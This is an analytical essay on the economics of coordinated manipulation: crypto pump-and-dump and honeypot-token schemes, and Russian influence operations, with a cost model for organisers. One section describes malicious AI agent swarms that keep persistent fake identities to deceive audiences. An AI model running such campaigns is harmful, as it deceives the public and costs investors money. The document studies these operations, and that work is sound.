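# Would AI agents change the economics of coordinated manipulation campaigns?

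## What a manipulation campaign is and what it spends money on

A coordinated manipulation campaign tries to move a price or an opinion using many accounts that follow one plan, while the public is unaware of either the plan or who is behind it. The practice is older than the internet. In the late 1920s, a group of investors called the Radio Pool drove shares of RCA, a maker of electric phonographs, up to $549 and then sold. The price fell below $10, and many outside investors lost their savings. *The Doge of Wall Street* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2021) recounts the episode and then discusses its present-day form, the crypto pump-and-dump, in which organisers buy a token, get others to buy so that the price rises, and sell to them at the top.

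The political counterpart is the influence operation, a campaign to shift political opinion or debate while hiding who is behind it. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran the best-known one around the 2016 US presidential election.

Both kinds have depended on paid or volunteer workers to write the posts, answer strangers, hand out tasks and maintain the accounts. AI systems can now do much of this work. How far this changes the economics depends on how much of the campaigns' spending went on this work and how much the campaigns earned.

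### Many accounts, one plan, concealment

Each of the three conditions excludes some kind of activity. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of a person with a single fake profile, who deceives people but coordinates with nobody. When thousands of users take up the same meme in an afternoon, their accounts act in sync without a plan, which *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls organic synchronization. A trade union that asks its members to post on the same day has the accounts and the plan but hides neither.

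Concealment counts as manipulation when it misleads the audience about something they would use to weigh the message, such as whether fifty voices are really one or whether somebody is paying for them. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, mentions participants in the Arab Spring who hid their identities to escape surveillance and reprisals. They hid their names, but not that they belonged to a movement or what it wanted.

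Platforms define these campaigns differently. Facebook introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behavior in 2018, and Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now limits it to networks in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has removed an earlier requirement that the network primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so a network that promotes a token could also fall under the rule. A ring of real people who post under their own names for secret pay would meet the three conditions above but probably not Meta's definition.

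Companies also classify the same activity differently. Google and Twitter both classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Mannocci and colleagues note that Reddit found low-quality, one-sided content but no breach of its rules. Campaign counts based on platform reports therefore depend partly on how each company classifies what it finds.

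### Hard cases

In January 2021 small investors on the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets bought shares in GameStop, a video game retailer, against hedge funds that had shorted it (sold borrowed shares that they would have to buy back). By 26 January the price had risen more than 600%. About 900,000 accounts traded the stock on 27 January, according to US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures reported by Price (2021). The buyers had something like a plan, but they discussed it in public. Three months earlier, one user had posted a video explaining how a fund's short position could set off a squeeze. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (Lucchini, Aiello and colleagues, 2021) counted 36,128 occasions on which forum users showed that they had their own money at stake, often with a screenshot of the position.

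Axios' *SEC debunks conspiracy theories about meme stock mania* (2021) reported that SEC staff concluded "positive sentiment" had sustained GameStop's price rise for weeks, more than short sellers buying back shares. On that evidence, the rise came from a crowd, not a campaign. La Morgia and colleagues call such events crowd pumps. In the two crypto imitations they studied, participants urged each other to hold, attempts to buy at a fixed hour failed, and the price took hours or days to peak, whereas a pump-and-dump usually takes minutes. The SEC's report left open whether anyone had manipulated social media to boost the positive sentiment about GameStop. A trader who ran a hundred false accounts within the crowd would have been running a campaign.

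Fan groups are harder to classify. Bruner's *How K-Pop Fans Actually Work as a Force for Political Activism* (2020) describes fans who make a hashtag trend for an idol's birthday or a new album. IBTimes UK's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that fans of the band BTS still do this, posting from different regions at the same moment. As long as each fan uses one account, the trend is a fair measure of how many fans care, and it misleads nobody. But DFRLab's *K-Pop Goes Info Ops* (2018) found an account that urged BTS fans to open several accounts each, and a fan who listed 17 of their own. Those 17 accounts look like 17 people, which conceals who is behind them even if the fan boasts about it to other fans. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy draws the same line, forbidding users from creating multiple accounts to "boost" hashtags but permitting "authentically coordinating with others".

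One borderline case is a June 2020 prank in which teenagers and K-pop fans reserved places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of attending. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because it involved no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook users. But Bruner reports that participants deleted their posts before the rally, so they did conceal the plan from its target.

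A paid influencer who discloses the payment is an easier case, because there is only one account and no secret. Meta bans the sale of content but exempts "clearly identified Branded Content". If one sponsor secretly pays fifty influencers to praise the same token in the same week, all three conditions hold, even though every account belongs to a real person.

Then there are the groups that announce openly that they are pumping. They gather on the messaging services Telegram and Discord, name an hour and an exchange, and tell members to be ready. Dhawan and Putniņš (2020), in *A new wolf in town?*, read the messages that went out for 70 such pumps and did not find one suggesting that the coin was undervalued. This looks like a plan with nothing hidden, but the organisers keep back a good deal:

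- They withhold the name of the coin until the start, which lets them buy first. Xu and Livshits (2019), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, point to a pump that the organisers called off because the coin's price was moving oddly. They could not have noticed unless they had already chosen it.
- They withhold their own identities, which encrypted messaging makes easy, as *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes* observes.
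- They hide the pump from traders outside the group, who see only a rising price. Of the 70 pumps, 27 came with a request that members hold on so that outsiders had time to buy. Groups also plant news, for instance that Goldman Sachs had begun offering a coin called Platinumx.

Prices also tend to rise before the announced start. Li, Shin and Wang (2025), in *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump*, interpret this as a sign that wealth may pass from outsiders to insiders. Open pump groups are candid only with their own members, and only partly so even with them, so they meet the definition.

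### Two layers of work, and the software that could do it

A language model is an AI system trained to produce and interpret text. An AI agent is a language model set up to use other software, so that it can log in to a site, read replies, keep notes and carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. This makes enforcement harder, because a developer that serves its model over the internet can close a customer's account but can't recall a file that people have already copied.

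A campaign has a persuasion layer, which consists of writing messages and talking with targets, and a coordination layer, which consists of assigning roles, timing actions, tracking results and adjusting the plan. In a local election, a volunteer who answers a question about the bus service at a voter's door is doing persuasion. The person in the campaign office who assigns volunteers to streets and crosses off the houses already visited is doing coordination.

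Writing and coordination can improve separately. Software can write excellent replies without being able to decide which account should post them, and a simple script can make a thousand accounts post the same clumsy sentence at the same time. Mannocci and colleagues quote a 1988 definition of coordination as the additional information processing required when several actors, rather than one, pursue the same goals. This extra work probably grows with the number of accounts.

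AI agents might take over both layers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory and pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content. The agents adapt in real time to the responses they get, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. The paper contrasts them with older networks, which relied on manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Much of what it describes was projection at the time of writing.

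### The organiser's account

For an organiser weighing up a single campaign, the sum is:

**expected gain = R − (M + O + A + K) − pS**

The amounts in the right-hand column are invented, and serve only to show how the terms fit together.

| Term | What it covers | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| R | Gross take: people reached × share who act × gain per person who acts | 50,000 × 2% × $20 = $20,000 |
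| M | Messages and conversation | $2,000 |
| O | Organising: assigning roles, timing, tracking results | $3,000 |
| A | Accounts and distribution | $4,000 |
| K | Capital put at risk | $3,000 |
| p | Chance that a platform, exchange or authority stops the campaign | 10% |
| S | Loss if that happens | $30,000 |

The costs M, O, A and K come to $12,000, and pS is 10% of $30,000, or $3,000. The expected gain is $20,000 − $12,000 − $3,000 = $5,000.

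K is the part of the stake the organiser expects to lose, plus fees and the cost of tying the money up. It excludes the rest of the stake because an organiser who buys a token normally gets much of the money back on selling it. S includes fines, lost accounts and frozen funds. R is calculated as if the campaign runs its course, so S must also include any take the organiser forgoes if the campaign ends early.

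M is the spending on the persuasion layer, and O is the spending on the coordination layer. If AI brought M down to nothing, the invented campaign would gain $7,000 instead of $5,000. If better conversation also raised the share who act from 2% to 3%, R would rise by $10,000, five times the whole saving on messages. But if the automated accounts were easier to spot, so that p went from 10% to 30%, pS would reach $9,000 and the campaign would lose $1,000 before any saving on messages. With other amounts, the order of these effects could change. But the saving on messages can never exceed what the organiser was spending on them, while the effect of a change in R has no such cap.

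### Where the take comes from

In a pump, R is money that comes from other traders. Dhawan and Putniņš show how in a simple model where each purchase of one unit raises the coin's price by a fixed amount β and each sale lowers it by the same amount. The organiser buys m units before naming the coin. Each member who joins then buys one unit at a price the organiser has already pushed up, and afterwards everyone sells in random order. The average member loses β(m + 2)/2, of which βm/2 goes to the organiser and β is the cost of trading.

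In their illustration, the coin starts at $5, β is $0.20, the organiser buys 10 units and 100 members join. The price reaches $7 before the announcement, peaks at $27 and falls back to $5. By the model's formula, each member loses $1.20 on average, of which $1 goes to the organiser, so R is 100 × $1 = $100. The organiser's gain per person who acts is that person's loss, less trading costs. A pump group therefore needs a steady supply of people willing to take a bad bet, and the two economists attribute that willingness to overconfidence and a taste for gambling.

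The share who act can be small. Xu and Livshits traced a November 2018 pump in which the largest of at least four channels had 12,333 members. The message naming the coin drew 1,376 views, and the whole pump produced 322 trades. Even if each trade had come from a different viewer, fewer than a quarter of the viewers and under 3% of the largest channel's members would have acted. The true shares were presumably lower, because anyone who bought and then sold appears at least twice in the 322. The number of "people reached" therefore depends heavily on whether one counts members or views, and a channel's membership is a poor guide to R.

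An influence operation seldom collects money from the people it reaches. Its R is what a sponsor is willing to pay, and the sponsor may pay even if no one changes their mind. Schroeder and colleagues recount that in the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the operation had no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. They do not call it an outright failure, since its aims included spreading uncertainty and distrust, which are harder to measure than votes.

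Multiplying the number of people reached by the share who act therefore describes an influence operation's income only if its sponsor pays by results. For a contractor on a fixed budget, R is the budget, even if nobody acts. A pump group has to close when its members stop buying because it has no income, but an influence operation that persuades nobody can continue for as long as its sponsor values the activity itself or believes the reports about it.

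## How crypto pump-and-dump groups are organised and what they earn

The organisers of a pump group have to recruit members, prepare them to buy at a particular minute and bring them back for the next pump, even though most will have lost money.

### One pump from start to finish

Xu and Livshits examined 412 pumps that Telegram channels organised between June 2018 and February 2019. An organiser opens a public channel in which nobody else can post and advertises it on forums such as Reddit and Bitcointalk. Once the channel has enough members, typically more than 1,000, the organiser announces a date, a time and an exchange a few days ahead and tells members to move money there. The organiser then counts down to the pump. Before one on 4 July 2018, the group Big Pump Signal reminded its roughly 70,000 Telegram followers 90, 34, 20, 10, 5 and 2 minutes ahead, according to Li, Shin and Wang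 in *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes*.

Along with the reminders, the organiser gives members rules to buy fast, praise the coin in the exchange's chat box and on social media, hold it for several minutes and sell in small pieces. The organiser presents these rules as a way for everyone in the group to profit from outsiders, but following them also keeps the price up while the organiser sells.

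Groups favour exchanges that don't check customers' identities and that list so many coins that the target is hard to guess. The coin has to be thinly traded, so that a given sum moves its price further, but not so thinly that the organiser can't buy a worthwhile stake. Dhawan and Putniņš divided coins into four equal sets by number of trades and found that organisers were most likely to pick from the second-least-traded set.

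The November 2018 pump that produced only 322 trades shows how little time members have to make a profit. The coin was BVB, made for supporters of the football club Borussia Dortmund, and its developers had not updated its code for more than a year. The fastest channel named it at 19:30:04, in an image designed to be unreadable by text-recognition software. Someone bought within a second, and Xu and Livshits suspect the order was automated. The price more than tripled and peaked after 18 seconds. The slowest channel named the coin at 19:30:23, when the price was already at its peak, so members relying on it had no chance of a profit. The price was below its opening level three and a half minutes after the start.

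Buyers who took whatever price was on offer spent 1.06 bitcoin, while sellers who did the same received 0.58. Xu and Livshits interpret the gap as a sign that many buyers never sold. But each of those purchases also had a seller whose offer was already waiting. La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Pump and Dumps in the Bitcoin Era*, looked for such sellers in a pump of a coin called OAX. They found a single sale of more than 4 bitcoin, at 41% above the starting price, in the same second that the first members were buying. They attribute it to the group's leaders, though an outsider could have placed the same order in advance.

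Within half an hour of a pump, the organiser posts a review that typically gives the starting and peak prices. The organiser includes the trading volume and duration only if they are flattering. A newcomer who scrolls back through the channel sees a series of large gains and can't tell that one of them lasted a few seconds.

### Paying recruiters in seconds

Many groups let some members see the coin's name before others. Some sell this VIP status for 0.01 to 0.1 bitcoin, about $71 to $710 at January 2020 prices. In groups with an affiliation system, members get earlier notice by recruiting new people. La Morgia and colleagues report that at Big Pump Signal, five recruits earned a member half a second's notice, 40 earned a second and a half, and 250 earned three seconds. *Sequence-Based Target Coin Prediction for Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump* (2022) describes private paid channels that give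 members much more notice, enough to buy the coin before the pump, sometimes in such quantities that the price jumps early.

Buying even a few seconds earlier is an advantage. In the OAX pump, ranked members bought about 65 bitcoin's worth of the coin in one second. Ordinary members bought about 26 bitcoin's worth two seconds later, after the first wave had pushed the price up. Li, Shin and Wang estimate that, on average, only people who buy in the first 20 or 30 seconds and sell soon afterwards make money.

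Affiliation lets organisers recruit without spending cash. A member who brings in 250 people is rewarded at the expense of lower-ranked members, who buy later and pay more. In the groups that La Morgia and colleagues joined, bots on Discord already issued personal invitation links and counted how many people had used each one, but the leaders made the decisions. They occasionally polled members on the time or the exchange, but never on the coin.

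Organisers still had little control over members. Big Pump Signal at first published a target price, hoping that outsiders would buy as the price rose. Members sold before the price reached the target, so the leaders stopped naming one. Organisers also need members to trust them. La Morgia and colleagues note that members resent learning a coin's name only after its price has risen. An organiser who buys heavily beforehand may earn more from one pump but have fewer buyers for the next.

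### How many pumps, and how large

Between July 2017 and January 2019, La Morgia and colleagues followed more than 100 groups. They published figures for eight:

| Group | Average volume per pump | Pumps | Main exchange | How members gain rank | Telegram users | Discord users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Pump Signal | $7.2 million | 32 | Binance | Recruiting | 72,097 | 104,830 |
| Crypto Coin B | $5.7 million | 6 | Binance | Paying | 166,689 | – |
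| Trading Crypto Guide | $2.4 million | 17 | Binance | Paying | 91,725 | – |
| Pump King Community | $932,000 | 18 | Bittrex | Paying | 7,771 | – |
| Crypto4Pumps | $491,000 | 47 | Bittrex | Paying | 11,716 | – |
| Crypto Family Pumps | $23,800 | 28 | Cryptopia | No ranks | 4,449 | 5,299 |
| Luxurious pumps | $5,000 | 16 | YoBit | No ranks | 6,020 | – |
| AltTheWay | $700 | 89 | YoBit | No ranks | 7,333 | – |

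The dollar figures cover all trading in the coin, and the organisers' profit is a small part of that. The figures also depend on the period measured. Trading volume in Big Pump Signal's 32 pumps was $82 million in the first six minutes, or about $2.6 million per pump, and $267 million over the full price swings, or about $8.4 million per pump.

The number of members explains little of the difference in how much money groups' pumps move. Pump King Community and AltTheWay had almost the same number of users, yet Pump King Community's average pump moved about 1,300 times as much money. The table suggests that the exchange and the kind of coin it lists matter more.

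Nobody has a full count of pumps. *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* (2019) identified nearly 5,000 on Discord and Telegram. Li, Shin and Wang collected 3,412 announcements made between May 2017 and August 2018, which covered 1,747 separate pumps because several channels often announce the same one. They found another 1,496 pumps between September 2020 and December 2021 on PancakeSwap, a decentralised exchange, where people trade through a program on a blockchain instead of through a company. In both periods, they found an average of three to four pumps a day.

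*PERSEUS* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) covers a looser kind of scheme. A channel posts prices at which to buy and sell a coin, other channels repeat the message, and followers act over up to three days. The researchers call this a crowd-pump, although, unlike the crowd pumps described earlier, it begins with instructions from a channel. They assembled 4,101 events between April 2018 and February 2024 from 2,103 Telegram channels, and used them to train and test a model that identifies "masterminds", the channels that others follow. The model then flagged 438 masterminds across 322 coins in new messages from February to October 2024.

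Those 438 are therefore not the organisers of the 4,101 earlier events, and several details suggest that the number overstates how many people were running pumps. In testing, one in five channels the model flagged was a false alarm. The paper's breakdown by coin adds up to 438, so a channel that led on two coins probably counts twice, and elsewhere the paper gives a total of 290. Some of the channels may simply be popular sources of trading tips, since five of the masterminds were promoting bitcoin, whose price a Telegram channel is unlikely to move, and one of the worked examples is advice to bet on a falling price.

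In *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity*, Moura, Paoletti and colleagues (2027) started from ordinary Telegram conversation instead of known pump groups. They searched more than 20 million messages, posted in 14,499 public channels on all subjects between July 2021 and July 2022, for days when unusually many messages mentioned a particular coin. They found 9,799 such bursts. In 302 cases, the coin's price and trading volume jumped after the first message. To filter out market-wide movements, they compared these coins with bitcoin and dollar-pegged tokens, which left 120 cases.

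The researchers classed 47 of the 120 events as pump-like, because the price gave back more than 70% of its rise or trading fell below 30% of its peak. They classed the other 73 as lasting reactions. The median message came 4.3 minutes before the price peak in the pump-like events and 14.5 minutes after it in the others. The 47 pump-like events involved $234.8 million of trading. Prices rose by about 10% on average, and a buyer at the peak who held on lost 14.8%.

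A false rumour that people soon stopped believing could leave the same pattern, so some of the 47 may have had no organiser. The method also appears to miss most small pumps, since Li, Shin and Wang found many more on PancakeSwap alone in an overlapping period. The most useful result for the economics of manipulation probably comes from the method's first step, where fewer than one in 200 bursts of messages led to a pump-like event. If most bursts have no effect, being able to produce more messages is of little use by itself.

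All these counts come from channels that anyone can join, and the averages describe groups that lasted long enough to be studied. Researchers have no data from private groups, and they lose access to some public ones. Of the 210 Telegram groups that Li, Shin and Wang identified for their first period, 81 were no longer accessible by September 2018. Failed pumps are probably missing too, because Dhawan and Putniņš included a pump only if the organiser went through with it and named the coin, and La Morgia and colleagues left out groups that had stopped operating.

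### Who pays whom

Dhawan and Putniņš estimated the organisers' gains from 355 pumps on the exchanges Binance and Yobit between December 2017 and June 2018. The price rose by 65% on average. Half of the pumps peaked within about a minute and a half, though a few slow ones raised the average to eight minutes. The price then returned to its old level within a day or two, and often within an hour, so anyone who had bought high and not yet sold lost money.

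The two economists treated all buying in the two hours before the announcement, worth $24.4 million, as the organisers' own. They valued the coins bought at the average price between the announcement and the peak. This gives a profit of $6.04 million, about 25% on the money used, or roughly $17,000 per pump. The profit is less than 2% of the $350 million traded in these coins on the days of the pumps. Subtracting fees and a generous estimate of trading costs lowers it to $5.44 million.

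The estimate could be too high, because some of the early buyers were presumably VIPs or unconnected traders, and the organisers may have sold for less than the average price. It could also be too low, because it leaves out anything organisers bought earlier or on a different exchange, which La Morgia and colleagues say some of them do. Li, Shin and Wang, who also infer profits from trades and count VIPs as insiders, estimate about $10,000 per pump on centralised exchanges and $1,300 on PancakeSwap.

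Some people other than the organisers also profit from pumps. Researchers can follow each address (the equivalent of an account number) on a blockchain. In *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,048 ordinary pumps on decentralised exchanges. They defined early buyers as those who bought in the week before the announcement and sold during the pump, and late buyers as those who bought after the pump had begun.

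| Ordinary pumps on decentralised exchanges | Share | Average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early buyers who gained | 60.4% | +$481 | +$3.5 million |
| Early buyers who lost | 39.6% | −$225 | −$1.1 million |
| Late buyers who gained | 13.4% | +$351 | +$8.8 million |
| Late buyers who lost | 86.6% | −$138 | −$22.4 million |

Nearly all the profits came from late buyers' losses, but the fastest late buyers made more than twice as much as the successful early buyers, a group that should include most of the organisers. Organisers therefore share the proceeds with anyone fast enough to exploit the crowd they assemble. Four in ten early buyers lost money, though early buyers also include people who happened to hold the coin and didn't know about the plan.

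### Why people join a losing game

Dhawan and Putniņš model how overconfidence and a taste for gambling draw people into a bet that loses on average. An overconfident member accepts that most people lose but expects to sell near the peak. A gambler treats pumps as a series of bets, which can appeal to them in a way that a single bet doesn't.

In one of their calculations, a gambler starts with $6 and plays pump after pump, losing 6 cents on average each time, with typical results about $4 either side of that. Because people tend to overrate small chances, the plan that appeals most to this gambler is to continue until the money is gone or has grown to $245. Like a lottery ticket, the plan offers a small chance of a large gain but loses money on average. By the model's formula, the chance of reaching $245 is a little under 1%, and players end with about $2.26 on average.

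The data fit both explanations. Dhawan and Putniņš used the returns on a group's last two pumps as a stand-in for its members' confidence. A rise in those returns from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 38% more trading in the next pump, and a comparable rise in the takings of bitcoin gambling sites with 24% more. These measures are indirect, since good past returns could attract people for other reasons. Li, Shin and Wang found stronger evidence in the records of individual wallets on PancakeSwap. Among people who had joined pumps, those with better past results were more likely to join again, and they lost more when they did.

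A member who remembers one lucky sale therefore has a reason to try again when the organiser's review lists peak prices at which others supposedly sold. Pump groups mostly promote taking part in pumps and say hardly anything about the merits of the coin. Dhawan and Putniņš sorted the groups' messages into four main types: details of pumps, advice on how to profit from them, success stories and offers of paid membership.

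### Small operators and tokens that nobody can sell

Since mid-2022, many channels that advertise pumps on decentralised exchanges have been running a simpler fraud with honeypot tokens, whose code lets ordinary people buy but prevents them from selling, or takes nearly everything they pay as a fee. Cernera and colleagues studied 3,677 operations that 83 Telegram channels announced as pumps between May 2021 and January 2025, and found that 2,629 of them (71.5%) used honeypot tokens. Almost all the ordinary pumps in these channels (94.5%) took place before June 2022.

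On 11 October 2022 a channel ran one of these operations with a token called VAULT. The creator made the token that morning, put about $2,800 into the pool that buyers would trade against, and sent about $9,700 to four other addresses, which the creator exempted from the trading restriction. Shortly before the announcement, the creator bought and sold the token 30 times to make it look active (wash trading). The channel named VAULT at 14:00, and 33 addresses paid a total of $1,589 and received nothing. The exempt addresses then bought heavily and sold, so that the price chart resembled a normal pump. The channel advertised a 2,000% gain and deleted the token's address, which made it hard for later members to check what happened. That evening the creator withdrew the money and sent it to a new address, which used it to set up the next token.

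By following such transfers, the researchers linked 27 operations that took place over 45 days. Two channels took turns advertising them. The operations made $80,069 in total, an average of just under $3,000 each. The flow of money suggests a single organiser, though the researchers could not prove that the people running the channels also created the tokens.

The researchers separated the organisers' addresses from the victims' by looking for addresses exempt from the restriction. They first searched the tokens' published code for lists of exempt addresses and kept the 1,316 that had traded during an operation. They then searched 129,090 instructions sent to the tokens after their creation and found 2,742 addresses that had been added to exempt lists. Removing duplicates left 4,039 addresses. To check these, they simulated a purchase and a sale from each one on a copy of the blockchain and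 confirmed that it could make trades that a fresh address could not.

The exempt addresses were 10.6% of the total but accounted for 72.5% of the buying and 92.6% of the selling, so most of the trading a victim saw was the organiser trading with itself. The researchers could read the code of only about two-thirds of the tokens in the study, so they probably missed some exempt addresses and counted them as victims.

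If each creator and the exempt addresses are counted as one party, the organisers gained $7.1 million and made money in 99.3% of operations, averaging $2,721. Those who lost money lost about $10 each. Among investors, 86.3% lost a total of $7.2 million, or $111 each on average, and the rest made an average of $13. The organisers' gains nearly match these losses, so almost all the money the victims lost went to the organisers, and no fast outsiders took a share.

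An operation of this kind needs fewer than 30 buyers on average and puts little of the organiser's capital at risk, because only the organiser can take money out. It does use up members' trust, so the organiser has to find new members or keep the old ones from noticing the fraud. The researchers' totals imply that the average investor's address appeared in about two operations, which suggests that some victims came back or that automated traders were buying whatever the channels announced.

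These profit figures do not account for the organisers' time, which the studies did not measure. An organiser who makes $3,000 every day or two could pay a helper and still make a good profit. AltTheWay's average pump moved $700, and its leaders can have kept only part of that, so a few hours of their work could easily have been worth more than the profit. Automating the writing would save little for either kind of group, because the announcements that Cernera and colleagues read followed near-identical templates in which only the token's details changed. For the smallest groups, savings would have to come from recruiting and organising.

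## How influence operations are staffed, what they cost and whom they reach

The sponsor of an influence operation may pay for an office, several departments and hundreds of employees. Court filings and leaks have revealed a good deal about two Russian examples, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg and the Social Design Agency in Moscow. People did most of the writing and supervising at both agencies, which makes them a baseline for judging what automation might change.

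### The Internet Research Agency

In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the agency, two companies that funded it and 13 Russians. According to the indictment, which BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces in full, the agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. From April 2014 another department, the "translator project", focused on the United States, and by July 2016 it had more than 80 employees.

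The employees who ran accounts were called "specialists". Managers divided them into day and night shifts so that posts would appear during American hours, and gave them lists of US holidays. Each specialist had instructions on how many accounts to run, what mix of text, graphics and video to use, and which accounts should only promote the main ones. The indictment gives no figures for these instructions, but *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* (Seddon, 2014) reported daily quotas from leaked agency documents. Each worker had to comment on news articles 50 times, maintain six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts, and tweet 50 times.

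Managers also tracked likes, comments and audience size, and reviewed posts for anything that didn't look American. In September 2016 a reviewer criticised the specialist behind a Facebook group called Secured Borders for attacking Hillary Clinton too rarely. Much of the agency's work was therefore coordination, which people did by reading each other's posts and writing feedback.

The agency worked to build audiences. Its Twitter account @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, gained more than 100,000 followers, and several of the agency's groups grew to hundreds of thousands. Specialists also held long conversations with individual Americans. To stage rallies in Florida in August 2016, they posed as local activists, wrote to Trump campaign staff and volunteers, and paid one person to build a cage on a truck and another to play Clinton in a prison uniform. Facebook advertisements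 for the rallies reached about 59,000 people in Florida, and about 8,300 of them clicked.

### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns. Since 2022 it has worked on Doppelganger, a campaign against Western support for Ukraine that copied the websites of newspapers such as *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* and filled the copies with its own articles. Fake accounts then posted links to the articles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which attaches internal SDA documents, identifies Russia's Presidential Administration as directing the work.

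According to Euromaidan Press, the firm has a monitoring team of 24 that follows more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day, an analytics department that studies audiences and drafts talking points, and a creative department that produces articles, cartoons, memes and comments. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) examines other leaked records, which mention "ideologists", eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". Managers told commentators whom to imitate, for example a 38-year-old German woman worried about industry and energy prices.

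The firm set itself targets that were easy to count. One project for Germany and France called for 180 memes, 60 cartoons and 400 comments on articles. Another plan called for 1,000 social media comments per country per day. These comments were to link to real news stories and to posts by well-known people, because platforms had begun to treat mass links to SDA's own sites as spam.

SDA claimed far more than this in an internal report, which put its output for the first four months of 2024 at 33.9 million comments, or about 280,000 a day. Eight commentators would each have had to write 35,000 a day, so software must have posted nearly all of them, unless the firm inflated the number. Analysts working for Germany's Foreign Office found just over a million German-language tweets from some 50,000 fake accounts in the four weeks to 20 January 2024. That is roughly an eighth of the monthly rate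 SDA claimed for all its targets together.

SDA had thus automated posting but not much of the thinking. In a 26-page proposal for a campaign in Ukraine, only six of the 23 products are ways of delivering content, while ten are monitoring or analysis and seven are the content itself. Each long article was to be professionally edited and come with ten ready-made comments and three teasers.

### Sorting the budgets by letter

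The most detailed figures for the organiser's account come from *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI affidavit against the chief accountant of Project Lakhta. Project Lakhta was the wider operation that included the Internet Research Agency, and only some of its work concerned the United States.

| Term | Project Lakhta | Social Design Agency |
|---|---|---|
| R (gross take) | At least its expenses: about $12.0 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017 | Unknown |
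| M (messages) | Unknown share, mostly wages | Unknown, but includes 27 translation invoices worth thousands of dollars |
| O (organising) | Unknown share, mostly wages | Unknown |
| A (accounts and distribution) | At least 0.8% of the proposed budget in the first half of 2018 | Unknown; includes advertisements, web domains and disposable accounts |
| K (capital at risk) | Probably near zero | Probably near zero |
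| pS (expected loss from being stopped) | No published amount | No published amount |

The figure for A adds up three items Holt lists: just over $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram advertisements, and $18,000 for "bloggers" and developing Twitter accounts. The proposed budget for those six months was more than 650 million rubles, or about $10.8 million at the affidavit's exchange rate. Other distribution costs, such as proxy servers and advertisements on the Russian network VKontakte, appear in the budgets without amounts, so the true share was higher.

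Wages probably made up most of the rest, but the filings don't separate wages from rent and equipment, or writers' wages from managers'. The Internet Research Agency had about 500 employees and spent about $1 million a month, according to records cited in Meduza's *Translators, psychologists and inventors* (2018). That is about $2,000 per employee per month, including overheads. At that rate, the 80 people on the US project would have cost about $160,000 a month, or $1.9 million a year. This is a rough estimate, because English-speaking staff may have earned more than the average.

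Without the split between M and O, it is harder to estimate how much AI could save. SDA had three times as many people monitoring as commenting, but this is weak evidence that O was larger than M, because monitoring also supplies writers with material and the eight commentators don't include whoever wrote the articles or drew the cartoons. The specialists in St Petersburg did both kinds of work in the same shift.

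As for pS, both organisations could expect to lose accounts, and neither seems to have minded much. One SDA plan for the United States called for "perishable" accounts. The European Union sanctioned the firm in July 2023 and the US Treasury in March 2024, yet it was still running campaigns in 2026. When Facebook exposed the Internet Research Agency's advertisements in September 2017, one of the agency's employees wrote to a relative about "a slight crisis here at work", but the agency stayed open until 2023.

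### The for-hire market

SDA is one seller in an international market. In *Industrialized Disinformation*, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) found private firms running online manipulation for political clients in 48 countries in 2020, and traced almost $60 million in spending on such firms since 2009. The sellers include public relations agencies, political consultants and freelancers, and the buyers include governments, parties and candidates.

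Some buyers use a seller abroad to hide where a campaign comes from. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes one such network in France and Spain, run by freelancers who were probably working for Russian clients. Meta also removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israeli operation that it believes served several clients. The operation backed or attacked politicians in countries including France, Togo and Angola, using the same methods in each.

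Prices seldom become public. In *Revealed: the hacking and disinformation team meddling in elections* (2023), *The Guardian* reported on journalists who posed as clients of Tal Hanan, an Israeli contractor whose group was called Team Jorge. Hanan told them he would charge €6 million to €15 million to interfere in an election. In leaked emails he quoted lower prices of $160,000 for eight weeks' work in a Latin American country in 2015 and $400,000 to $600,000 a month for Kenya in 2017. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica turned down the Kenyan offer as more than its clients would pay. These are all asking prices, and Hanan's services included hacking, so they are weak evidence of what a campaign of posts and comments costs to run.

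A sponsor who hires a contractor can count posts but can't easily tell whether they changed anyone's mind. This gives the contractor a reason to produce whatever the sponsor can see, as cheaply as possible. If the fee is fixed, each dollar spent on careful persuasion comes out of the contractor's profit.

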